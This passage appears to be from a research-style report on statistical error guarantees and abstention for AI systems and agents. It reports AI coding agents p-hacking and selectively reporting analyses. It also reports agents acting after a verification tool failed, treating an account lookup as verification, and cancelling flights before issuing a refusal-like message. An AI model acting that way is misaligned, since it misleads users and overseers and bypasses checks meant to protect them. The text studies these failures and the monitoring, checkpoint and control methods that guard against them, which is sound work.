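All these corrections require counting every test that was run. Suppose the agent with the ten p-values had also run 90 other tests, all with p-values above 0.05, and left them out of its report. With all 100 tests counted, the Benjamini–Hochberg limit for the smallest p-value would be 0.0005 instead of 0.005, and no finding would be accepted. A hundred tests of false hypotheses would produce five p-values below 0.05 on average, which is as many as the agent found.

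Readers are unlikely to detect the missing tests from the final report. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), each agent tried 100 ways of analysing a dataset and reported one, at a cost of about $1.68. Agents with opposite political or scientific views often reached opposite conclusions from the same data, yet 86% of the reports passed a review by another AI model. Most of the analyses were defensible, and the bias came from which ones the agents tried and which one they reported.

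Newer models may not respond to assigned views in this way. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, repeated the immigration part of the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, and the effect disappeared. But the same models still searched for significant results. The team gave agents data from an imaginary job-support programme with no effect on anything, and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, Sonnet 5.5 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. Some agents tried to correct for multiple tests, but this didn't solve the problem because the set of analyses they corrected for also depended on the data.

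Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't need a count. It applies the agent's chosen analysis to many random subsamples of the data, and separates those where the result looks at least as significant as the original from those where it doesn't. It then restarts the agent on each subsample, with no memory of the first run, and records how often it picks the same analysis. If the original p-value is *u*, and the agent picks that analysis in a share *a* of the favourable subsamples and a share *b* of the others, the corrected p-value is

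*ua* / (*ua* + (1 − *u*)*b*).

If the result does not influence the choice, *a* equals *b* and the p-value stays the same. In one test, GPT-6-Luna analysed data from a well-known study of fast-food restaurants and reported that a higher minimum wage had increased employment, with a p-value of 0.025. It picked the same analysis in 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others, which raises the p-value to 0.043.

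This method cut GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5% on the data with no effects. But when the programme had a moderate effect on employment, the method detected an effect in 49% of the datasets, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance. It needed 240 to 640 reruns of the agent for each simulated finding, and it may not produce a result if the agent rarely picks the same analysis twice.

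A simpler solution is to run the agent's chosen analysis once on data the agent hasn't seen and use that p-value. The team needs to collect more data for this or keep some where the agent can't reach it. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' chosen analyses on fresh datasets with no effects, only 4% to 6% of the results were significant, about what a valid 5% test should give. If the agent submits several findings for this check, the team knows how many there are and can apply Benjamini–Hochberg to them.

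## Setting the threshold from data, with an error guarantee

Most of the numbers that AI systems attach to their answers lack the known meaning of a p-value from a valid test on fresh data. The acceptance threshold is a probability, but a system has only a raw signal, such as a model's stated confidence, the probability it assigned to its own words, the share of attempts that agree, or a verifier's score. A signal is calibrated if 90% of the answers are right when it reads 90%. If a model states 90% on 200 labelled cases and gets 150 right, the team should treat its 90% as 75%.

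Confidence signals are often poorly calibrated. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six openly available models on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. Their average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%, and they were most overconfident where they erred most. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models to state their confidence on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, although two models did better than the human tester.

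A poorly calibrated signal can still rank answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. After an audit removed 13, the model tried the other 87. In about 71% of pairs of one settled and one unsettled conjecture, the settled one had the higher stated probability. With enough labelled cases, a team can estimate how often answers are right at each level of such a signal. Calibration cannot improve the ranking, though. If right and wrong answers get the same signal, any threshold that accepts the right ones also accepts the wrong ones.

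### Confident mistakes

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. The system draws several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. Ten answers in one group give 0, and two groups of five give 0.69. A low value suggests that the model knows the answer, but a consistent mistake also produces a low value. Vote share has the same limitation.

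Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found many such mistakes when Qwen3 4B, a small model, answered trivia questions. They added a correctness probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state after it processes the question to predict whether the answer will be right. The probe often flagged wrong answers that had zero entropy. With another small model, Ministral 8B, on biomedical questions, no entropy-based signal could bring the error rate down to 15% unless the system abstained on nearly every question. Thresholds tuned for a strict target let through far more errors than intended. Combining entropy with the probe brought the error rate much closer to the target.

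The combination helped in most of their tests, but not reliably with semantic entropy on the hardest set, where the probe itself was hard to calibrate. All four models were small, and all the answers were short. Kotte also combined several signals, but this never certified a system that the best single signal could not. One likely reason is that Kotte's signals all came from the model's outputs, whereas the probe uses information from inside the model.

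### How many labelled cases a certificate needs

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run the whole system on tasks like those it will face, and label each output right or wrong.
2. Pick a signal level, and count the accepted cases and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate among accepted cases.
4. Use the most permissive level whose bound is within the target, and abstain below it. If no level qualifies, always abstain.

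If the true error rate is 5% or more, the chance of seeing *n* accepted cases without an error is at most 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at *n* = 59, so 59 accepted cases without an error certify, with 95% confidence, that the rate is under 5%. Each error in the sample raises the number needed:

| Error rate to certify | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
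| Under 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These are accepted cases. If the level accepts one task in five, the team has to label about 295 tasks to get 59.

A team that tries 20 levels may find one that looks good by luck. A Bonferroni correction limits each level's chance of a false certificate to 0.25% instead of 5%, which raises the number of accepted cases needed without an error from 59 to 117. Geifman and El-Yaniv search by repeated halving, so with 1,000 labelled cases they test only 10 levels and need 104 such cases. Kotte avoids the correction by starting at the strictest level, relaxing it step by step and stopping at the first failure. This procedure can give a false certificate only if the first bad level in the sequence passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. However, the strictest level may accept too few cases to pass, which ends the search at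 once.

The number of cases needed also depends on the bound. The table uses the exact binomial calculation, which suits outcomes that are either right or wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a common general-purpose bound, would need 600 error-free cases to certify an error rate under 5%.

### What each guarantee covers

The certificate above is a high-probability bound, meaning that at most 5% of teams that followed the procedure would certify a level that is too lax. Conformal methods usually give a guarantee that holds on average instead. They assume that the labelled cases and the new case are exchangeable, that is, equally likely to appear in any order.

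Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a simple rule for choosing the level. If *B* is the largest possible loss on one case, the system uses the most permissive level for which

(total loss on the *n* labelled cases + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

Adding *B* treats the next case as the worst possible. The expected loss on the next case is then at most *α*.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule to language models. The system draws several answers, has the model judge which agree, and abstains if too few match. A wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, and a right answer or an abstention as 0. With 999 labelled questions and a 5% limit, the threshold may let through at most 49 wrong answers, because (49 + 1)/1,000 is 5%.

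The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers only 10% of questions, half of its answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. A user who sees only the answers might reasonably expect far fewer of them to be wrong.

The limit also applies only to the average over possible sets of labelled cases, and a team has only one set. With 100 labelled examples, *ConformalGuard* (2026) kept the average false-alarm rate on legitimate cases below its 1% target, but the rate for individual sets could exceed it. The paper recommends at least 1,000 examples. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe a stronger guarantee, which involves splitting the labelled cases into three parts, finding a threshold on each and using the strictest. With 95% confidence, the risk is then at most 2.72 times *α*, so a team that wants a 5% limit has to set *α* at about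 1.8%.

The rule is harder to extend to the error rate among accepted answers, because it requires a loss that never rises as the system becomes stricter. Wrong answers as a share of all questions meet this condition, but the error rate among accepted answers can rise. If 5 of 100 accepted answers are wrong and a stricter threshold removes 20 right ones, the rate goes from 5% to 6.25%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the actual loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the limit.

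Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, require the error rate to stay within the target at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one. With a 15% target, the error rate among accepted answers averaged 14.3% on one set of questions, of which the system answered 46%, and 13.8% on another, of which it answered 59%. This guarantee holds only as the number of labelled cases grows without bound. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) gives guarantees for finite samples when changing one labelled case barely moves the chosen threshold.

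Conformal selection deals with a whole batch of accepted cases. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) shows why a guarantee averaged over all cases is not enough for such a batch. In a search for drugs against HIV, only 3% of the molecules were active. A standard conformal method gave each molecule a set of possible labels that contained the true one 90% of the time, but about 80% of the molecules it labelled only "active" were inactive. Even at 99% coverage, more than 35% of them were inactive. The method met its average because it gave most molecules both labels, which always included the true one.

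Their alternative turns each score into a p-value. In a simple version, they count the inactive labelled molecules that scored at least as high as the new one, add one, and divide by *n* + 1, where *n* is the number of labelled molecules. If 4 of 999 labelled molecules were inactive and scored at least that high, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. They then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg method to the p-values to choose the list.

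| Method | What it limits | Cases counted | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial certificate | Error rate | Accepted only | High probability |
| Conformal abstention | Wrong answers | All, with abstentions as zero | Average |
| Conformal risk control | Any loss that never rises with strictness | All | Average |
| Conformal selection | False discovery rate | Accepted only | Average |

As with any false discovery rate, none of these guarantees covers an individual answer, or even one kind of question.

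### Losses that come in degrees

Some errors do more harm than others. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) therefore allows the loss to be any number from 0 to 1, such as the money wasted on an inactive drug or the distance between an AI's radiology report and an expert's. One of its guarantees limits the expected total loss over a batch, and the other limits the expected average loss per accepted case.

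Suppose a team reviews 1,000 patches and sets the limit at 0.01. The first guarantee allows a total loss of 10, so the team could accept only 20 patches and lose 0.5 on each. The second guarantee would rule that out, because the average loss on accepted patches would be 50 times the limit. The first suits a team that can tolerate a fixed amount of total damage, and the second suits one that wants every batch of accepted patches to be low-risk.

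The method gives each case an e-value, built so that the e-value times the unknown loss is at most 1 on average. For the first guarantee, the system accepts a case if its e-value is at least 1/*α*. The loss on an accepted case is then at most *α* times that product, so the expected loss is at most *α*.

A system can meet a limit on errors by accepting almost nothing, so Yu and Liu jointly certify a maximum average loss among accepted cases, a minimum share of cases answered, and a lower bound on usefulness. If no threshold meets all three requirements, their program returns "infeasible". On one set of images, the thresholds it certified let the system answer 22 percentage points more cases than a simpler method based on Hoeffding's inequality, but the simpler method did better on another set.

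### When no useful certificate is possible

Sometimes the team can tell before calibrating that a target is out of reach. If a system is wrong on a share *μ* of all tasks and the target error rate among its answers is *α*, it must abstain on at least

(*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

of them. This minimum assumes a perfect signal, so that every abstention removes an error. Kotte gives the example of a 72-billion-parameter model that makes errors at a rate of 24% when extracting names. To get down to 10%, it must abstain at least 15.6% of the time. If a repair agent wrote one patch per bug and 95% were wrong, it would have to abstain on at least 94% of bugs to meet the same target.

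Real signals require much more abstention. Kotte tried to certify 716 combinations of model, dataset, signal and target, with target error rates of up to 20%. The best of three bounds certified 80 of them and the weakest 51. Success depended mostly on the task. The best bound certified 72 of the 88 combinations in which losses varied little, but only 8 of the other 628. In the main test, every certified system stayed within its target on new data from the same source.

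Relaxing the target error rate makes certification easier. At a target of 40%, the best bound certified 28% of the combinations for extracting names. That may be good enough for sorting documents for human review, but not for a team that needs 90% of its patches to be right. A better generator helps more. Within one family of models, the average error rate fell from 49% to 36% as size grew from 3 to 14 billion parameters, which reduces the minimum abstention needed to meet any target. These models are now old, and many of the same tasks could probably be certified with current ones.

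### Limiting how far a new policy departs from a trusted one

A threshold for accepting answers is not enough for an agent that acts, because a new version of the agent may choose different actions altogether. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trusted policy whose failure rate is acceptable. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The method caps the new policy's probability for each action at *β* times the trusted policy's, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. As *β* increases, the result moves from the trusted policy to the unchanged new policy.

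In an invented example, a trusted agent changes a server's configuration in 2% of tasks, and a new agent does so in 40%. Configuration changes cause a failure half the time, and other actions 1% of the time.

| Cap (*β*) | Share of tasks with a configuration change | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 14% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 25% | 13.3% |
| 20 or more | 40% | 20.6% |

With a 10% limit on failures, the team could use a cap of 5 but not 10. The team chooses an acceptable failure rate, and the method finds the cap. A quantilizer also caps how much more likely an action can become, but the team chooses that cap directly.

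The method sets the cap using records of the trusted agent's actions. With a cap of 5, the new agent changes the configuration about seven times as often as the trusted one, so each recorded configuration change counts about seven times as much in the estimate. The method starts with a small cap and raises it until the estimated failure rate, plus a margin for the next case, exceeds the limit, then keeps the previous cap. Every smaller cap must also pass, because the largest cap that looks safe may do so only by chance, a problem known as the optimizer's curse.

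The guarantee again applies to the expected failure rate, which is at most the limit plus a term that is small if changing one record barely moves the cap. Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights because the exact ones take too much computing. When they used the method to choose training data for a prediction model, rule violations stayed at the 20% target and the model's predictions improved. In another test, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated molecular design problem. Without a cap, over 80% of its proposals became unusable. Limits somewhat above 60% slightly improved the best results, probably because the model wasted fewer tests.

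The method needs a trusted policy and the probability that each policy gives to an action. It can't approve an action that the trusted agent never takes, because any multiple of zero is zero. There is also little evidence about rare actions. In the example, 1,000 tasks would contain only about 20 configuration changes.

### When new cases differ from the labelled ones

All these guarantees depend on new cases resembling the labelled ones. *C-GRPO* (2026) shows that when they don't, the guaranteed rate falls by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new cases, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. If that distance is 0.2, a 90% guarantee becomes a 70% guarantee. A team can rarely measure the distance for its own tasks, so the formula mainly shows how quickly a guarantee can weaken.

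When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, 14 of 16 systems exceeded their 10% target. The new tasks were also much harder, with error rates of 40% to 84% before any abstention. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that some scoring methods kept their guarantees on a new dataset with one model but not with another, so success with one model is weak evidence that a guarantee will hold with the next. Replacing the generator can also invalidate a guarantee, just as it changes a verifier's error rates.

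Raising the number of candidates also makes the labelled cases differ from the new ones. Because of the optimizer's curse, a threshold set on single answers does not apply to the highest-scoring of 32. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) proves that best-of-N selection can make stated confidence less calibrated even when the verifier makes no errors. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) restored the guarantee by selecting the labelled cases the same way as the new ones, but with 32 candidates the system then accepted at most 0.5% of cases in three of the four main settings. The labelled sets contained only 74 and 122 problems, and larger sets might have let the system accept more cases.

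An adversary can break a guarantee without changing the tasks. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that a 90% guarantee calibrated on models answering alone held only 74% of the time when the models saw peers agree on a wrong answer.

### Noticing the failure and recalibrating

The clearest sign of failure is a rising error rate in a fresh random sample of accepted answers. A sudden change in the share of tasks answered, or in the typical signal value, can appear earlier but is less reliable. Signals can also look normal while the error rate rises, particularly if a new generator is more confident in its mistakes.

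Some systems adjust the threshold as feedback arrives. In Kotte's tests on data that drifted gradually, this cut the share of systems that exceeded their error target from 60% to 4%. On the 16 transfers between datasets, it did no better than a fixed threshold. A stricter monitor, which was given the right answer for every task, including those the system declined, stayed within the target on all 16. Kotte proves that feedback on released answers alone can't guarantee staying within the target at every moment, because conditions can change just before the next answer.

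*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) gives a weaker guarantee with less feedback, using only a thumbs up or down on each released answer. A thumbs down is also evidence against every more permissive threshold, since each would have released the same wrong answer. The number of errors above the target grows at most with the square root of the number of tasks, even if an adversary chooses the questions. With 100 times as many tasks, the limit on excess errors per task is therefore ten times smaller. The guarantee is compatible with Kotte's proof because it allows the system to exceed the target for a while.

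Whenever a team changes the generator, the instructions, the number of candidates, the verifier or the kind of task, it should recalibrate before releasing more answers. Recalibrating only on a fixed schedule is not enough, because a model update the day after calibration can void the certificate. Between changes, regular audits can catch slower drift. Suppose a team labels 100 random accepted answers each week and investigates if at least 10 are wrong. If the true error rate is 5%, the team will investigate in about 3% of weeks. A single audit has about a 94% chance of detecting a rise to 15%, but only about a 28% chance of detecting a rise to 8%.

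How often a team should audit depends on how much harm errors could do between audits. A system that answers 1,000 questions a day with a 15% error rate gives 1,050 wrong answers in a week, compared with 350 at the 5% limit. If those 700 extra errors would do too much harm, the team needs to audit daily or release fewer answers. The team should also label some of the cases the system declined, because otherwise it cannot tell whether a stricter threshold is still necessary.

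## When an agent should hold back from acting

A wrong answer does no harm until someone relies on it, but an action takes effect immediately. An agent that sends a message, deletes a file or pays a bill may have no way to undo the step, so it has to decide whether to abstain before it acts. The agent also learns much of what it needs to know by working on the task, so its evidence changes as it goes. Stopping halfway may leave things worse than finishing or never starting.

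Suppose a traveller asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Getting the new seat is worth 1, keeping the old booking is worth 0, and having no flight is worth −9. The chance that a window seat is available is 80%. If the agent cancels first, the expected value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9, or −1. If it cancels only after finding a window seat, the expected value is 0.8.

Cancelling also changes the value of abstaining. Suppose the only free seat is on a night flight, which the traveller values at −2. The agent should keep the old booking if it hasn't yet cancelled it. After cancelling, doing nothing is worth −9, so booking the night flight is better if there is no time to ask.

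### Look up, verify, then commit

The agent can avoid most of this trouble by leaving the irreversible steps until last.

| Stage | Rebooking a flight | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Read the booking and search for later flights | No seat fits the request |
| Verify | Check the traveller's identity and the fare rules | A check fails or doesn't run |
| Take reversible steps | Put a temporary hold on the new seat | The airline refuses the hold |
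| Commit | Buy the new ticket, then cancel the old one | The price or seat has changed |

Lookups and checks rarely do damage, so an agent can run them on weak evidence, and what they reveal can improve its later choices. The acceptance threshold applies to the commit action. When a task needs two commit actions, the agent should choose the order in which a failure between them does less harm. Buying a new ticket before cancelling the old one can leave the traveller with two tickets, which is expensive, but cancelling first can leave the traveller with none. The agent should also repeat the most important lookup just before it commits, in case someone else has taken the seat.

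*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases how much an agent should check on the assumptions behind a request, such as that only one reservation matches the traveller's name. For each assumption, the agent must have seen that it is true, have the user's answer, or tell the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. The agent should look up the answer if it can, and otherwise ask the user.

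However good its judgement, an agent can't reliably decide whether to ask before acting if it hasn't looked up the facts that decision depends on. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything the agent can read looks the same whether one reservation matches or two, it is equally likely to act without asking in both cases.

### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested whether agents abstain when they should. They built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, with 541 tools for looking things up, verifying them or changing them. The tasks in a pair differ in one detail of the request, the tools or the data, so that the agent should act in one task and abstain in the other. The table gives the eight reasons to abstain and the share of pairs in which a model got both tasks right, averaged over 17 models.

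| Reason to abstain | Example | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The user asks the agent to send "the patient's record" but names no patient | 51% |
| Ambiguous request | "Clean up my Gmail" could mean archive or delete | 39% |
| Contradictory requirements | The user wants the same cabin class and a different one | 33% |
| High stakes, with no sign that the user has considered them | The user wants to post their salary to the whole company | 36% |
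| No suitable tool | The user wants a Slack message, but the agent has only email | 67% |
| A necessary tool fails | The third of four steps always returns an error | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says the meeting is at 2 pm, but the calendar shows 3 pm | 28% |
| A risk that appears on the way | Files in a temporary folder carry the label "do not delete" | 55% |

To abstain correctly, an agent had to refuse or ask a question, and not take the critical action. A program checked the actions, and an AI judge read the final reply. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right, and one that acts at random gets at most 25% of them right.

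The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and 13 of the 17 stayed below 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, but with a different pattern of errors. Gemini handled 90.5% of the tasks that called for action and 65.4% of those that called for abstaining, while Opus handled 76.5% and 79.0%. (Each model ran each task once, and the margin of error is about 5.5 points, so small differences mean little.)

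In many cases, agents failed to abstain even though they had the information they needed. When the reason to abstain appeared only during the task, 74% of the agents that failed had already seen it in a tool's output. In one task, the agent was allowed to cancel a trip only if it could verify the traveller, but the verification tool always returned an error. GPT-5 tried the tool four times and then refused to cancel. GPT-5.5 tried five times and cancelled anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 never called the tool. It looked up the traveller's account and treated that as verification.

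### Committing first and declining afterwards

Sometimes an agent takes an irreversible step and only then reports that it can't do the task. In one pair, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The traveller was left without a flight. The contradiction was in the request itself, so a careful reading at the start would have revealed it.

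This happened in 2.6% of the runs in which agents should have abstained, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did it in about one in ten such runs that involved changing something. It is particularly misleading because the final message reads like a refusal. A user could believe that the agent had held back, and a test that grades only the message could count the run as an abstention.

An outcome can also look safe by accident. Three models tried to send $5 million from a personal account that held less than $5,000, and only the low balance stopped the transfer. A test that recorded only whether the money moved would have scored these models as cautious.

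### Is holding back a separate skill?

Liu and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to abstain is largely independent of its ability to do tasks. Within each model, success on one version of a pair barely predicted success on the other (average correlation −0.10). Newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly at abstaining, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining.

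That conclusion may be too strong, because eagerness to act raises the score on one version and lowers it on the other, whatever the model's ability. The team's further analysis separates eagerness from the ability to tell the two versions apart. That ability was lowest for GPT-4o, the oldest model, and highest for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It rose across the Claude models and from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's new model told the versions apart about as well as its old one but was more eager to act. So general progress seems to help, though unevenly, and training that rewards action can cancel the benefit.

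Instructions to be careful mostly change how readily an agent acts. A strict instruction to check every request and refuse when in doubt raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 40% to 63% of pairs. The same instruction lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score from 59% to 51%, because it then abstained on 41% of the tasks it should have done, up from 19%. A team should find out whether its agent acts too often or abstains too often before telling it to be more careful.

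### Results for newer models

More recent models do better, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used 60 new pairs of possible and impossible tasks. It ran models in a harness, the program that connects a model to its tools and controls when it stops. With a basic harness, GPT-5.6-Luna got 48.3% of pairs right and GPT-6-Astra got 70.0%. An improved harness raised GPT-5.6-Luna's score to 70.0%. The model abstained correctly more often (83.3%, up from 61.7%) and completed more of the possible tasks. The same harness raised the scores of 19 other models by an average of 12.5 points, so part of the problem is in the software around the model.

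Zhao and colleagues gave agents 16 tasks, such as canceling a reservation under a name that matched two reservations, and varied what the search revealed. The table shows how often the agents acted without asking. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

| What the search shows | 36 earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Both records | 20% | 0% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
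| One record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3% to 14% |
| One record and no sign of another | 79% | 93% to 100% |

In a simulated shop, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the first. When the lookup returned the added customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the search gave a count of two, the newest models always opened the second record and then stopped, while most earlier agents didn't open it. In the case shown in the last row, even a perfect agent would have had no reason to stop, so whoever builds the search tool has to fix the problem. When the lookup also required the customer's street, task completion stayed close to its level with a single customer.

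Agents that are careful about actions may not be as careful about answers. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents questions that their search results could not answer. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 abstained on only 1.4% of them, and on 3.2% when the search tool refused to return an answer. A direct instruction in the prompt raised this to 17.3%. Three other agents, all smaller or older, abstained on 24.4%, and on 83.7% when the tool refused. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which follows 15 agents, finds that recent gains in capability have brought only small gains in reliability.

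### Checkpoints between the agent and its tools

A team can put a check outside the model, in the software that carries out its actions. The agent can then propose a bad step but can't take it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, built three such checkpoints, which run before each use of a tool:

1. The first checks that the request contains every required field. "Give Sarah a bonus" fails if it doesn't say which Sarah, how much or why.
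2. The second checks the current state of the system, with up to five retries half a second apart.
3. The third asks a separate model whether the user has explicitly approved this particular action. That model sees the conversation but not the agent's reasoning, which makes it harder for a manipulated agent to mislead it.

If a check fails, the software blocks the step, reports what is missing, and has the agent ask the user, run one limited check, or hand the task to a person. The team that deploys the agent decides in advance which tools need approval, so approval doesn't depend on the model's assessment of risk.

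Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on 144 simulated scenarios about staff records and computer infrastructure. The agent should have paused in the 120 hazardous scenarios and had everything it needed to proceed in the 24 safe ones. The table shows results for four of the models. Each cell gives the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent paused, followed by the share of safe ones it completed.

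| Model | No policy | Written instruction | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

With only an instruction to pause, GPT-4o completed one of the 24 safe tasks, apparently because it kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. The checkpoints blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazards for all seven models and let through 75% to 92% of safe tasks. Some of the unblocked cases may not have been dangerous, since an agent that refused on its own never reached a checkpoint and so wasn't counted as blocked.

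The evidence is preliminary. The scenarios came from 24 originals that a model varied, and there are so few safe tasks that each one changes the second figure by 4 points. Checkpoints also take work to maintain. A team with a dozen tools can write a policy for each, but a company with hundreds needs people with the authority and knowledge to decide what each tool requires.

### A limit on harmful taps and swipes

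The checkpoints rely on rules for each tool, and such rules are difficult to write for an agent that operates a phone by tapping on whatever the screen shows. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to estimate the risk of each tap, swipe or text entry the agent proposes. If the risk is below a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a second model decides whether to ask the user, have the agent reconsider or end the task. Both models treat the user's original goal as fixed, so text on the screen can't replace it with a new instruction.

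Conformal risk control sets the threshold to meet a limit the user chooses, such as 1%. Feng and colleagues describe this as a limit on the share of automatic actions that are harmful, but their formula, like the one for conformal abstention, takes the share of all proposed steps, including blocked ones. If the agent carries out only a fifth of the steps it proposes, a 1% limit allows 5% of its actions to be harmful on average. The limit also applies to steps, not whole tasks, so an agent that reached the 1% limit on tasks of 20 proposed steps would average one harmful action every five tasks.

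On 150 tasks that people wrote to tempt agents into harm, CORA handled 80% correctly, compared with 44% for AutoGLM, a phone agent with no added safeguard. But CORA's harm rate was 4.4%, slightly above AutoGLM's 3.6%. It also intervened unnecessarily 19% of the time, compared with under 2% for AutoGLM. On 150 ordinary tasks, CORA's rate of unnecessary intervention was only 0.4%. On another benchmark, it caught 76% of the unsafe cases but also flagged 54% of the safe ones.

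CORA therefore seems better at judging when to step in, but these tests don't show that it prevents more harm than leaving the agent alone. Its guarantee doesn't cover the 150 tasks, which differ from the ones used to set the threshold. In a separate test on 1,075 cases, it stayed well within a 5% limit.

### Rejecting actions that might be harmful

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, makes a more theoretical proposal, in which a guard evaluates an action using many theories of how the world works. Each theory predicts how likely the action is to cause harm, and the guard updates the probability of each theory as evidence arrives. Because the true theory is unknown, the guard calculates an upper limit on the probability of harm and rejects the action if that limit is too high.

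With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true probability of harm is at every step no higher than

max over *i* of [P(theory *i*, given the data) × P(harm, according to theory *i*)] / (*δ* × *P*₀),

where *P*₀ is the probability the guard gave the true theory at the start. The proof uses the same idea as e-values. Evidence can be misleading for a while, but the chance that it ever pushes the true theory below *δ* times its starting probability is at most *δ*. Otherwise, the true theory still has a probability of at least *δP*₀. Multiplying that probability by the harm the true theory predicts can't give more than the maximum over all theories, and dividing by *δP*₀ gives the limit.

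Suppose *P*₀ is 10% and *δ* is 5%, so the guard divides by 0.005, or multiplies by 200. If the maximum comes from a theory that is 1% likely and predicts a 1% chance of harm, the limit is 0.0001 × 200, or 2%. A guard that tolerates 1% would reject the action, even if it is safe under every likely theory. A second version drops theories that have become very improbable and takes the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts. If the 1%-likely theory remains and no other remaining theory predicts more than a 1% risk, the limit is 1%.

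The main difficulty is that nobody knows *P*₀. If it is one in a million, the guard has to multiply by 20 million, and almost no action passes. If the true theory isn't on the list, the guarantee doesn't hold. A real guard would also have to estimate these probabilities with a trained model, because the exact calculation over every plausible theory of a company's computer systems is impractical. The proof doesn't cover errors in those estimates. Someone also has to define harm, and the guard does nothing about harms outside that definition.

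### Small risks add up

Limiting the risk of each action can still allow a large total risk, as with repeated use of a quantilizer. If each action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, 1,000 independent actions have a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. Keeping the total at 1% would require a limit of about 0.001% per action.

The safest way to set such limits is to divide a total risk limit among the actions, as the Bonferroni correction does for hypothesis tests. The chance of at least one harm is never more than the sum of the separate risks, even if they are related. An agent with a total limit of 1% and five commit actions could allow 0.2% for each, provided its lookups carry no risk. If two would do the job, it could allow 0.5% for each. Cutting unnecessary commit actions is therefore often easier than making each one safer.

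When the risks share a cause, such as a misunderstanding about which database is the live one, harms cluster. The average over 1,000 actions is still one harm, but most runs have none and a few have many. A checkpoint that pauses the agent after the first sign of damage is especially useful here.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish guidelines for their models' behaviour that cover irreversible actions. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should take special care with destructive actions, because pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before them. Claude should also look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and reversible, because waiting for a reply can waste a lot of time. Ideally, it should raise doubts before a task begins, like a surgeon who declines an operation rather than stopping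 in the middle.

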